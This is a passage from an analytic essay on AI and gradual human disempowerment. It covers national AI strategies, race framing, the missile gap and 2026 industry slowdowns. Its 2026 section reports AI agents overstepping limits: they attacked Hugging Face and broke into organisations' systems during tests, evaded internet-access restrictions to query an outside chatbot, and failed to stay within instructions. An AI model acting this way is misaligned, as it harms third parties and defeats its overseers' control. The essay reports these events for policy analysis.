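Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of human influence. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and a long fall in that share as AI spread would support their hypothesis. A fall would not be conclusive, because globalisation or weaker unions could also cause one, and citizens might keep their political power even with lower wages. They therefore also want to track AI's own share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. In politics, they would track AI's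 role in writing laws and running the security forces, and whether elections still change what governments do.

The most useful comparison would involve work that AI can already do without people. Suppose call centres in two countries could buy the same system at the same price, and it handled complaints as well as their staff. If unions and laws in one country still gave workers a say in how employers used the system, and that country's call centres kept their customers, the STS argument would have evidence from the kind of case that matters most to it. If workers lost their say in both countries, the older histories would be a poor guide to AI.

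## What national AI strategies say is inevitable

Whether workers keep a say over AI depends partly on whether their governments think anything is left to decide. Since 2017, many governments have published national AI strategies that describe what AI will do to the country and how they intend to respond. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines how China, the United States, France and Germany described that future.

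"Talking AI into Being" treats a national AI strategy as part policy and part public storytelling. A company can also describe an attractive future with AI, but a government can spend public money and change the law to bring that future about. The paper covers China, the United States, France and Germany because their companies lead in AI and their decisions affect it far beyond their borders.

Bareis and Katzenbach collected fourteen documents, five from the United States and three from each of the other countries. They took anything a government had officially labelled an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, provided it contained some policy measures. They made an exception for an American announcement from June 2021 to cover President Joe Biden's new administration. The documents include China's 2017 development plan for AI, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron, a Pentagon strategy and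 the report of a White House meeting with business leaders.

They first read all the documents closely, regardless of country, and noted recurring themes. Then they grouped the themes and asked how the groups fitted together as an argument. They paid more attention to rhetoric than to budgets or laws. They found the same argument in all four countries: AI is inevitable and necessary, but its consequences are uncertain, so the nation needs leadership.

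### The argument the four governments shared

Some politicians made AI seem inevitable by describing it as a break with everything before it. Macron said in March 2018 that the revolution was not 50 or 60 years away and that "it is happening today". Others presented AI as the next in a long line of national triumphs. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, recalled that American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both kinds of history make AI seem to advance by itself and draw attention away from the people who fund and build it.

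Governments mostly justified the need for AI by pointing to competition with other countries. The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would weaken the United States' defences and lower its standard of living. German officials wrote in 2018 that in the digital economy "the fast beat the slow". Anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to ask for a slower pace, because doing so seems to put the country's prosperity at risk.

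Governments were much less definite about what AI would bring. Chinese officials hoped it would help with an ageing population and environmental limits, and Kratsios spoke of industries "we can't yet imagine". Governments also mentioned dangers. Together, these hopes and fears gave leaders a task. The Chinese government called for stronger leadership and told officials to carry out the plan "with a spirit of hammering nails". Macron said people could count on him to build a European renaissance. Kratsios wanted government, industry and universities to share the work.

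### A fixed future that leaders promise to shape

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this argument is inconsistent. If AI is a historical force that sweeps over societies, it is hard to see how a president could steer it. They think the inconsistency is politically useful because talk of inevitability discourages people from asking whether to adopt AI at all, and talk of uncertainty gives them a reason to follow a leader.

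Part of the contradiction disappears if the two claims concern different things. A government can believe that somebody will build powerful AI whatever the government does, and also that it can influence who profits and under what rules.

These governments offered citizens a say in how the country should use AI, but much less say in whether a particular school or court should use it. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the technology law scholar Julia Powles, who complained that people always try to fix AI systems and never consider "a different system or no system at all". STS scholars could call such a strategy an inevitability narrative, a public account that presents a technological future as fixed and leaves people to choose only how to adapt.

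### Four visions of what AI is for

The governments disagreed about the society AI should help create. Germany focused on manufacturing, under the slogan "AI made in Germany", and linked the technology to the values of its constitution. Officials promised to promote "freedom of action and self-determination for each and every citizen".

France had a more philosophical vision, in which AI would serve medicine, clean transport and human progress. Macron invoked Descartes and said that governing the technology was "a moral responsibility". He also warned that democracies could succumb to an "Orwellian syndrome" if technology became a means of control.

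Under President Donald Trump, the American government described AI as "a tool to empower the American worker" and trusted free markets to develop it. The state's main job was to remove obstacles. Biden's officials still expressed national pride but put more emphasis on giving researchers access to computing power.

China's leaders wanted AI to keep society orderly as well as make it richer. They planned "an all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment", in which officials could detect changes in the public's mood and respond before trouble started. This is probably the kind of control Macron was warning against.

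Bareis and Katzenbach are not surprised by these differences, because the countries have such different cultures, economies and political systems. The visions may therefore show how governments fitted AI into ideas they already had.

### How a strategy could produce lock-in

A strategy could also make its vision harder to abandon. Bareis and Katzenbach describe how governments pay for research, support businesses and write rules, so that an announcement gradually turns into projects, organisations and infrastructure. A region that has built a data centre, trained technicians to run it and laid a power line to supply it would find changing course far more expensive than a region where a minister has only given a speech. Politicians also stake their reputations on what they have announced, and an option can become an obligation once others rely on it.

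The result is lock-in, where earlier investments and promises make it hard to change course. Supporters of a technology may welcome this because it also means they have defeated their critics.

Bareis and Katzenbach put this claim more strongly in their abstract than in the article. They write in the abstract that national strategies "yield a performative lock-in function", but in the article they write that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects" and that public resistance, patent disputes or the fall of a government could interrupt it.

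Their evidence supports only the cautious version. They read documents and did not measure how much governments spent, what firms built or how much it would have cost to stop. A strategy also locks in little if a new president can discard it. They note that governments revise and sometimes drop their strategies, and that the American approach changed substantially after the 2016 election.

### How strong the evidence for a shared argument is

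Bareis and Katzenbach chose four powerful countries that had decided to write AI strategies. A government that writes one probably thinks AI is important, so it is unsurprising that all four said so. Governments that saw no need for a strategy might have described the future differently.

They also chose the themes themselves, and they do not report how many documents contain each part of the argument or whether another reader would have sorted the passages the same way. Readers have to judge from the quotations, some of which fit the theme of inevitability poorly. The Chinese government wrote that AI "will profoundly change human society and life", which predicts large effects but does not call them unavoidable. Trump said that new technologies "could improve" almost every aspect of life. In the speech about oil and medicine, Kratsios said that "we can take hold of the future and make it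 our own". Macron followed his remark about the revolution by saying that France had to choose.

These quotations show that governments thought AI was important, urgent and already on its way. "Inevitable" is often the researchers' own word for that attitude.

The genre may also partly explain the pattern. A ministry writing a strategy for ports or rural broadband would probably also say that the world is changing, the country must keep up, there are risks and opportunities, and the ministry will take charge. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that their scheme might also fit the promotion of nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering, though they did not test this. If it does, the shared argument would be better evidence of how governments write about new technology than of what they believe about AI.

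### Fear and hope in 22 European strategies

A larger study found similar rhetoric in smaller countries. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) analysed 22 strategies, totalling 1,068 pages, that the governments of 21 countries in the European Economic Area published between September 2017 and February 2020. Another nine countries in the area had no strategy at the time.

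They use "normative entrainment" to mean that readers gradually bring their thoughts and feelings into line with the values in a text. They found three kinds of story that could have this effect. In the first, governments attached values such as fairness and human dignity to AI. In the second, governments made AI feel familiar and national. Czech officials, for example, pointed out that a Czech writer had coined the word "robot". In the third, governments combined hope with fear to create urgency. The Belgian text says AI "can set us free", then warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind".

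Bucher and colleagues found that appeals to emotion often depended on a determinist account of technology, whose tone they describe as "comply or perish". A warning about falling behind frightens only readers who believe that AI will keep advancing and that other countries will take it up. Governments therefore tended to present policy as managing a process already under way, and less often as a question for democratic debate.

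Unlike Bareis and Katzenbach, these researchers had some evidence about what the strategies' writers intended. Over six months, one of them sat on three committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled that in one country the president had imposed the rhetoric. The researchers report that their interviewees saw strategies as a way to justify later action by presenting AI as inevitable. But the adviser they quote in support spoke of a mandate, not inevitability, and three interviews cannot represent 21 governments.

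They checked their reading with software that scores the emotional tone of each sentence. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but most documents contained some negative ones. Austria and Iceland had a notably larger share of negative sentences than many other countries. Iceland put its warnings near the beginning, while Belgium and Austria spread theirs throughout.

These scores are only a rough guide. The software was designed for social media posts and may wrongly score a dry discussion of risk management as alarmed. Italy stood out for the intensity of its negative passages, but the researchers had translated the Italian text with an online tool, which may have altered its tone even though they checked the translation. They did not study how readers reacted.

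Some of the agreement between the documents may also come from officials borrowing from each other, rather than from 21 governments reaching the same conclusion separately. The European Commission had asked all member states to have a strategy by mid-2019, and that year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published a report on what such strategies should cover. Bucher and colleagues cite other researchers who think governments copy familiar stories partly to avoid blame if a policy fails.

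### What governments wrote in 2025

Both studies cover documents from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments have since written about much more capable systems. In 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the European Commission published the *AI Continent Action Plan*, and China's State Council published *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which sets out the policy usually known as "AI Plus". The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, together with the *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response*.

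| Government | What it wrote about the future | Money and rules |
|---|---|---|
| White House | AI's potential is "ours to seize, or to lose" | Agencies should limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules may make it less effective, and should buy only models free of "ideological bias" |
| China's State Council | By 2035 China "will have fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society | Smart devices and AI agents should pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030; no budget figure |
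| European Commission | "This trend will continue", about the growing abilities of AI models | A plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, with €20 billion for up to five very large computing centres; the AI Act |
| UK government | "If this continues", AI could be the best means of achieving the government's goals | Fifty actions, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030 |

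The Commission made the firmest prediction. It expects the next generation of models to move towards artificial general intelligence, which it describes as "matching human capabilities". It uses this forecast as a reason to invest in bigger computing centres in Europe, though a system that could match people at most tasks would also affect how much employers and the state need them.

British officials wrote "If this continues" in one passage, which leaves open the possibility that AI progress will slow. But when they explained why Britain should work closely with leading AI companies, they took continued progress for granted, beginning with "As the technology becomes more powerful".

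China's AI strategy, in English translation, is worded as if its goals had already been met, but this is weak evidence of determinism. Chinese verbs have no future perfect tense, so the English wording is partly the translators' choice. Translations of later plans by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contain similar phrases. One gives a target for 2027 as an innovation system for energy and AI that "will have been established". Planners may simply be stating targets in the usual way.

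The American phrase denies that the country's success is certain, but it assumes that the benefits are there for somebody to take. *AI Action Plan*, the government's website for the policy, leaves out the doubt about the country's success and states that under Trump "our Nation will win".

Some measures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will spread by itself. The White House complained that large organisations were adopting AI slowly, partly because they distrusted or did not understand it, and called for a "try-first" culture. The Chinese leadership ordered officials to strengthen propaganda and build "a broad and cohesive social consensus". A government that expected everyone to adopt AI anyway would have less need to persuade them. Officials could answer that they only want to speed up the inevitable, but they would have to explain why slower adoption elsewhere would not last.

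### Whether the four-part argument still holds

Governments still argue that AI is necessary. British officials found it "hard to imagine" reaching their goal for economic growth without it. The White House linked AI to prosperity and national security, and the European Commission linked it to Europe's competitiveness. China has changed its emphasis somewhat. In 2017 its leaders called AI "a new focus of international competition", but its 2025 policy is mostly about domestic growth and services. That policy also describes AI as a public good for all humanity, though China still wants to take the lead in applying it.

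The strategies also express uncertainty about AI. The Commission wrote that the full impact of AI "is still unfolding". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy of the American document, acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. China's State Council listed errors, bias and opaque models among the risks it wanted to prevent.

All four governments then called for leadership, but they differed on who should provide it. The White House wanted private companies to lead, with fewer regulations. China required officials to keep the Communist Party in charge throughout. The Commission planned computing centres that governments and investors would fund jointly. Britain offered to be "the best state partner" for companies at the frontier.

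The visions also remain distinct. America's is national dominance, and it promises that AI will help workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The Chinese government imagines "a warmer smart society", with AI in farms, classrooms and hospitals and as a source of emotional comfort for lonely people. It still includes a role for AI in public security, but says much more about consumers and families than it did in the passages Bareis and Katzenbach quoted. The Commission wants trustworthy AI that respects European values, and modelled its computing centres on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. British officials wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", so that it could profit from the technology and influence its values.

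Few lower-income countries can hope to be makers in that sense. Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2023 that aims to use AI to grow the economy and improve lives, and to make the country known for responsible and inclusive innovation. Its priorities include skills, data, computing capacity and adoption by government and business. Rwanda can decide where its clinics and ministries use AI, but it has almost no influence over whether American or Chinese companies build more powerful models. "Someone will build it" is therefore a reasonable description of a small country's situation, but it is less convincing from a government whose own companies are building the models.

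The shared argument has survived, but inevitability is its weakest part. The 2025 documents state more firmly that AI needs to be adopted than that it cannot be avoided. A fairer test of the scheme would ask readers unfamiliar with it to read these documents alongside strategies for other technologies.

The differences between the visions matter less for gradual disempowerment than they seem to. The governments behind them all want AI to spread widely through the economy, and a patriotic factory, a harmonious smart city and an ethical European hospital could all end up employing fewer people.

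A rule that keeps people necessary or in charge would make a difference. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The American promise not to replace workers is much weaker, because the plan's measures for workers are mainly training, labour market research and help for people who lose their jobs to AI. These may be useful, but none of them would stop an employer from replacing its staff. China's State Council wants to steer investment towards areas that create many jobs, which could slow the loss of work if local officials took it seriously.

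### Signs of lock-in since 2017

China's AI strategy has been the most continuous. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, AI Plus continues the strategy Beijing began with its 2017 plan. Officials have since extended it to particular sectors. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* is a translation of a plan to select 1,000 model companies, and CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* covers a similar programme for schools. As more ministries get their own targets, more officials have a reason to defend the policy.

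In the United States, by contrast, the rules have changed with the president. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI as soon as he returned to office in 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that most of the new plan consists of proposals, although Trump signed three executive orders alongside it to put some of them into effect. A later president could revoke those orders too. The aim of keeping America ahead in AI has lasted longer than any of the rules, since Trump and Biden both pursued it.

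Britain and the European Union have had less time. The UK government reported after a year that, by its own count, it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. That count does not show how hard the actions would be to reverse. The Commission expects spending on Europe's supercomputers and smaller AI centres to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. But most of the €200 billion is money it hopes to attract, and investors can still refuse. *Back to the future*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that the EU's plan does not deal effectively with the obstacles to European AI.

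Even China's continuity does not prove lock-in, since its leaders may have kept to the plan because they still want what it offers rather than because stopping would be too difficult. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to find a government that wanted to cut back but could not. The European computing centres may eventually provide a case. If a future Commission lost interest in them, their survival would depend on how much it had already spent, how many researchers and companies relied on them, and whether the regions that had won them were willing to let them close.

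## The claim that countries are in an AI race

Governments usually justify their AI strategies by saying that other countries will get ahead if they hesitate, and many politicians and executives call this a race. Race framing is the description of AI development as a contest between countries or firms that one will win. It combines four claims:

- There are identifiable rivals.
- They want the same thing.
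- The contest has a finish.
- Coming second is very costly.

A contest can have some of these features without the others. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to put a person on the Moon, and that contest ended in July 1969. But the Soviet Union lost little except prestige by failing to get there first.

Ordinary economic competition has no finish line. Toyota and Volkswagen have competed for decades, and the one that sells fewer cars in a given year can still make a profit. In an arms race, countries build weapons because their rivals are building them, and a country that falls far behind may be in danger. An arms race need not have a finish line either, and rivals can agree to limits without either side winning, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

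The right policy depends on whether any country can win outright. If none can, a country that slows down for six months can catch up later, but if the first to finish stays ahead permanently, six months could be decisive. According to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, people who accept the race metaphor come to see regulation as a handicap and cooperation as irrational.

### The dangers of talking about a race, running one and winning it

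*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of someone winning it. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing. Officials who think they are in a race have less patience for arguments about what AI should be for, and they may treat foreign researchers as opponents.

An actual race gives developers a reason to spend less time on safety. It also makes conflict more likely, since a country that expects to lose might attack its rival's data centres while it still can. And if one government or company wins, it could hold enormous power over everyone else, even if its AI works as intended.

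These dangers need different remedies. Calmer language might improve public debate, but it would not stop a company already skipping safety tests. Better tests would make racing safer but would still leave the winner with too much power.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race rhetoric had some basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

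Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. By then American politicians and executives were talking about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was taking part in such a race, and he worried that American policy might provoke one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on another paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. These companies have a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to check it carefully, but they could still be right.

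### Rivals and their aims

The United States and China are rivals in AI, and so are the companies within each country. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American AI company's closest competitor is therefore usually another American company. Congress could relieve the pressure from domestic rivals by slowing all of them equally. On Amodei's figures, the country could delay by a few months without losing its lead, but probably not by several years.

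It is less clear that the United States and China want the same thing. The White House's 2025 AI plan names dominance as a goal, and in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chinese official plans put much more emphasis on using AI in factories, schools and hospitals. But some Chinese companies have the same ambition as American ones. The founder of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer, has said it aims to build AGI, and the company reproduced key parts of a new OpenAI model within about two months of the model's release. The Chinese government could also shift its emphasis to AGI quickly, because building AGI requires many of the same chips and engineers as putting AI to use in the economy.

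Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The gap suggests that the United States is trying much harder or can more easily afford to, but these figures leave out most government money. In 2025 China announced a state-backed fund meant to raise about a trillion yuan, then roughly $138 billion, over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. American export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending does not prove that they want to spend less.

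Those controls are good evidence that governments act on the rivalry. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

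The same week, however, President Donald Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. He seems to want to keep a lead rather than reach a finish line. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, rejects the race metaphor and instead describes a struggle over infrastructure and access to it, which fits the chip controls well.

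### Whether there is a finish

Nobody has established what would count as finishing the race. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed superintelligence in November 2026 without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The subtitle of Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* states that neither country can achieve "true tech dominance".

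People who believe the AI race has a finish line often have recursive self-improvement in mind, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If progress became much faster once AI could do this alone, the first country to reach that point might move far ahead of the others. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was beginning across the industry. In November he added that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon. If he is right, the fact that competitors have caught up easily in the past is weak evidence that they could do so afterwards.

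A sudden lead might still be temporary, because rivals could steal the model or work out how it was built. A country also would not gain much by finishing first if it could not control its AI. In a memo of 30 November, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended.

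### The cost of coming second

A large lead in AI could matter to a country's security. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. If a later model made the attack practical, a country whose rival got that model first might be unable to keep its communications secret.

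The harm of losing the race depends partly on how AI affects older weapons. A country with nuclear missiles can deter a stronger opponent as long as some of those missiles would survive an attack. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether AGI would upset that balance or mainly give many more people destructive abilities. A country that came second would have more to fear from a change in the nuclear balance, but the spread of destructive abilities to small groups would endanger the winner as well.

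There is good evidence that countries are rivals in AI and that falling behind would have serious consequences, but the evidence that they share a goal is mixed. The idea that the race has a finish line remains a hypothesis about technology that does not yet exist. The competition governments can observe now looks economic, with some features of an arms race.

The competition could disempower people even if it never ends, because firms and states would still be under pressure to automate after somebody built the first superhuman system. If the race did end, the winner might at least have a chance to slow down.

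### The missile gap

American officials once made costly decisions while badly overestimating a rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Parkinson and Potter (1975) write in the CIA study *Closing the Missile Gap* that American policymakers began to worry that year that the Soviet missile programme had overtaken their own. People soon called this supposed lead the missile gap.

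In early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* notes that the Air Force expected a number near the top of that range. In April 1960, however, a group of analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site. After spy planes, and later satellites, had photographed more of the country, the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reports this change, which the agencies called a "sharp downward revision". Historians now put the number at about four.

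Presidents had to choose weapons while the estimates were still wrong. Under Dwight Eisenhower, the United States agreed to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the following month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and money to double production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. By October 1963, when it had several hundred ICBMs of various types, its analysts believed the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational launchers, according to a later estimate published by the U.S. State Department.

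The build-up continued after belief in the missile gap had ended, so that belief cannot have been its only cause. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and Kennedy's advisers wanted enough of them to survive a surprise attack. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) likewise attributes the alarm only partly to the intelligence estimates, because the surge of Soviet missile tests and space flights had also influenced analysts, politicians and the public.

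The rivalry was real, though. Americans who doubted the missile gap in 1960 were right about the numbers, but the Soviet Union was building missiles. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Outsiders can estimate China's position in AI somewhat better than they could once count missiles, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. But a model that a company or an army keeps secret is much harder to detect than a missile site. An estimate such as "six to twelve months behind" is therefore probably more reliable for systems that people outside China have used than for secret military ones.

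### The companies that stopped after accidents

Events in 2026 test more directly whether competitors can slow down. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

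Within weeks, some of their employers did slow down because of accidents. OpenAI discovered that month that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

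OpenAI had to stop again in September. An agent in training got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

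OpenAI's decision to stop shows that competition does not always force a company to continue. But OpenAI had a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did, since a company whose software attacks strangers risks lawsuits and losing customers. Stopping for that reason is different from agreeing with competitors to limit AI development.

### What the companies agreed

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed something closer to an agreement. He wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

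His plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

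Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither Altman nor Amodei made a binding promise about speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, later complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were giving evaluators less than full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

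American antitrust law makes it difficult for rival AI companies to agree to slow down. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced what customers got for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These do not prove that the companies made a deal. The subscribers objected only to rivals slowing down together, not to a company doing so by itself. Amodei had already asked the government to make it legally possible for companies to discuss slowing down together.

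STS scholars could find support for their view here, because competition between these companies depends partly on a law that Congress could change. The law punishes companies for agreeing with each other to hold back. Congress might have good reason to keep it, because it also protects customers from companies that agree to sell worse products at higher prices.

In late September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. By the end of November, according to Ya Libnan, the government had passed no new laws and enforced no real limits.

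### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic then slowed down unilaterally. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the training delay.

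This is the best example from 2026 of a company choosing to hold back without an accident forcing it to, but it is a modest one. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these measures as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

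Google had not slowed its releases. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will lose customers to Google because of the delay. If Anthropic does and then abandons its caution, people who think no company can hold back alone will have a good example.

Amodei wants a law that would bar every leading developer, for 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except in safety work. Altman and Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could exceed only after proving that their safeguards work. The proposals are compatible in principle, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had agreed to the other's.

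In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, because he values AI's benefits and thinks people can build it safely, the race is only part of his reason for continuing to develop AI.

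### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Neither government welcomed the September proposal. Alberto reports that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi called the idea a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason to be suspicious, given what Amodei wrote. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and he also supported tighter controls on chips. China would have had to slow down when it was already behind and the United States was trying to keep it behind.

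When Xi visited Washington in late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments nevertheless announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Around the same time, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

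Before the next summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the US and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, and that they would keep competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

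The most specific commitment was about armed forces. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new commitment appears to extend that promise to other uses of force.

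That is directly relevant to gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues worry about rulers who no longer need soldiers' cooperation. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer supervises a system that chooses hundreds of targets. Neither government has explained how the other could check.

None of these agreements obliges either country to train fewer models, use less computing power or wait before releasing anything. An early warning about an AI accident, sent through the incident channel, might still prevent a misjudgement like the missile gap, when American officials had to work out a hostile country's strength from incomplete evidence. The channel would be less useful for judging who is ahead, since each government would decide what to report. Agreed restraint would require at least one country to accept a limit because the other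 had accepted it too, and each would need a way to verify that the other was complying.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

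## Whether predicting disempowerment helps bring it about

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. The prediction that people will lose influence to AI whatever anyone does could be one. If enough executives, officials and voters believe it, they may automate faster and object less, and the loss may follow. By contrast, Americans who believed in the missile gap acted on a Soviet lead that did not exist, but their belief did not create one.

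### Merton's bank and the opposite case

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduced the term with the example of an invented bank. It is 1932 and the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. The prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right all along.

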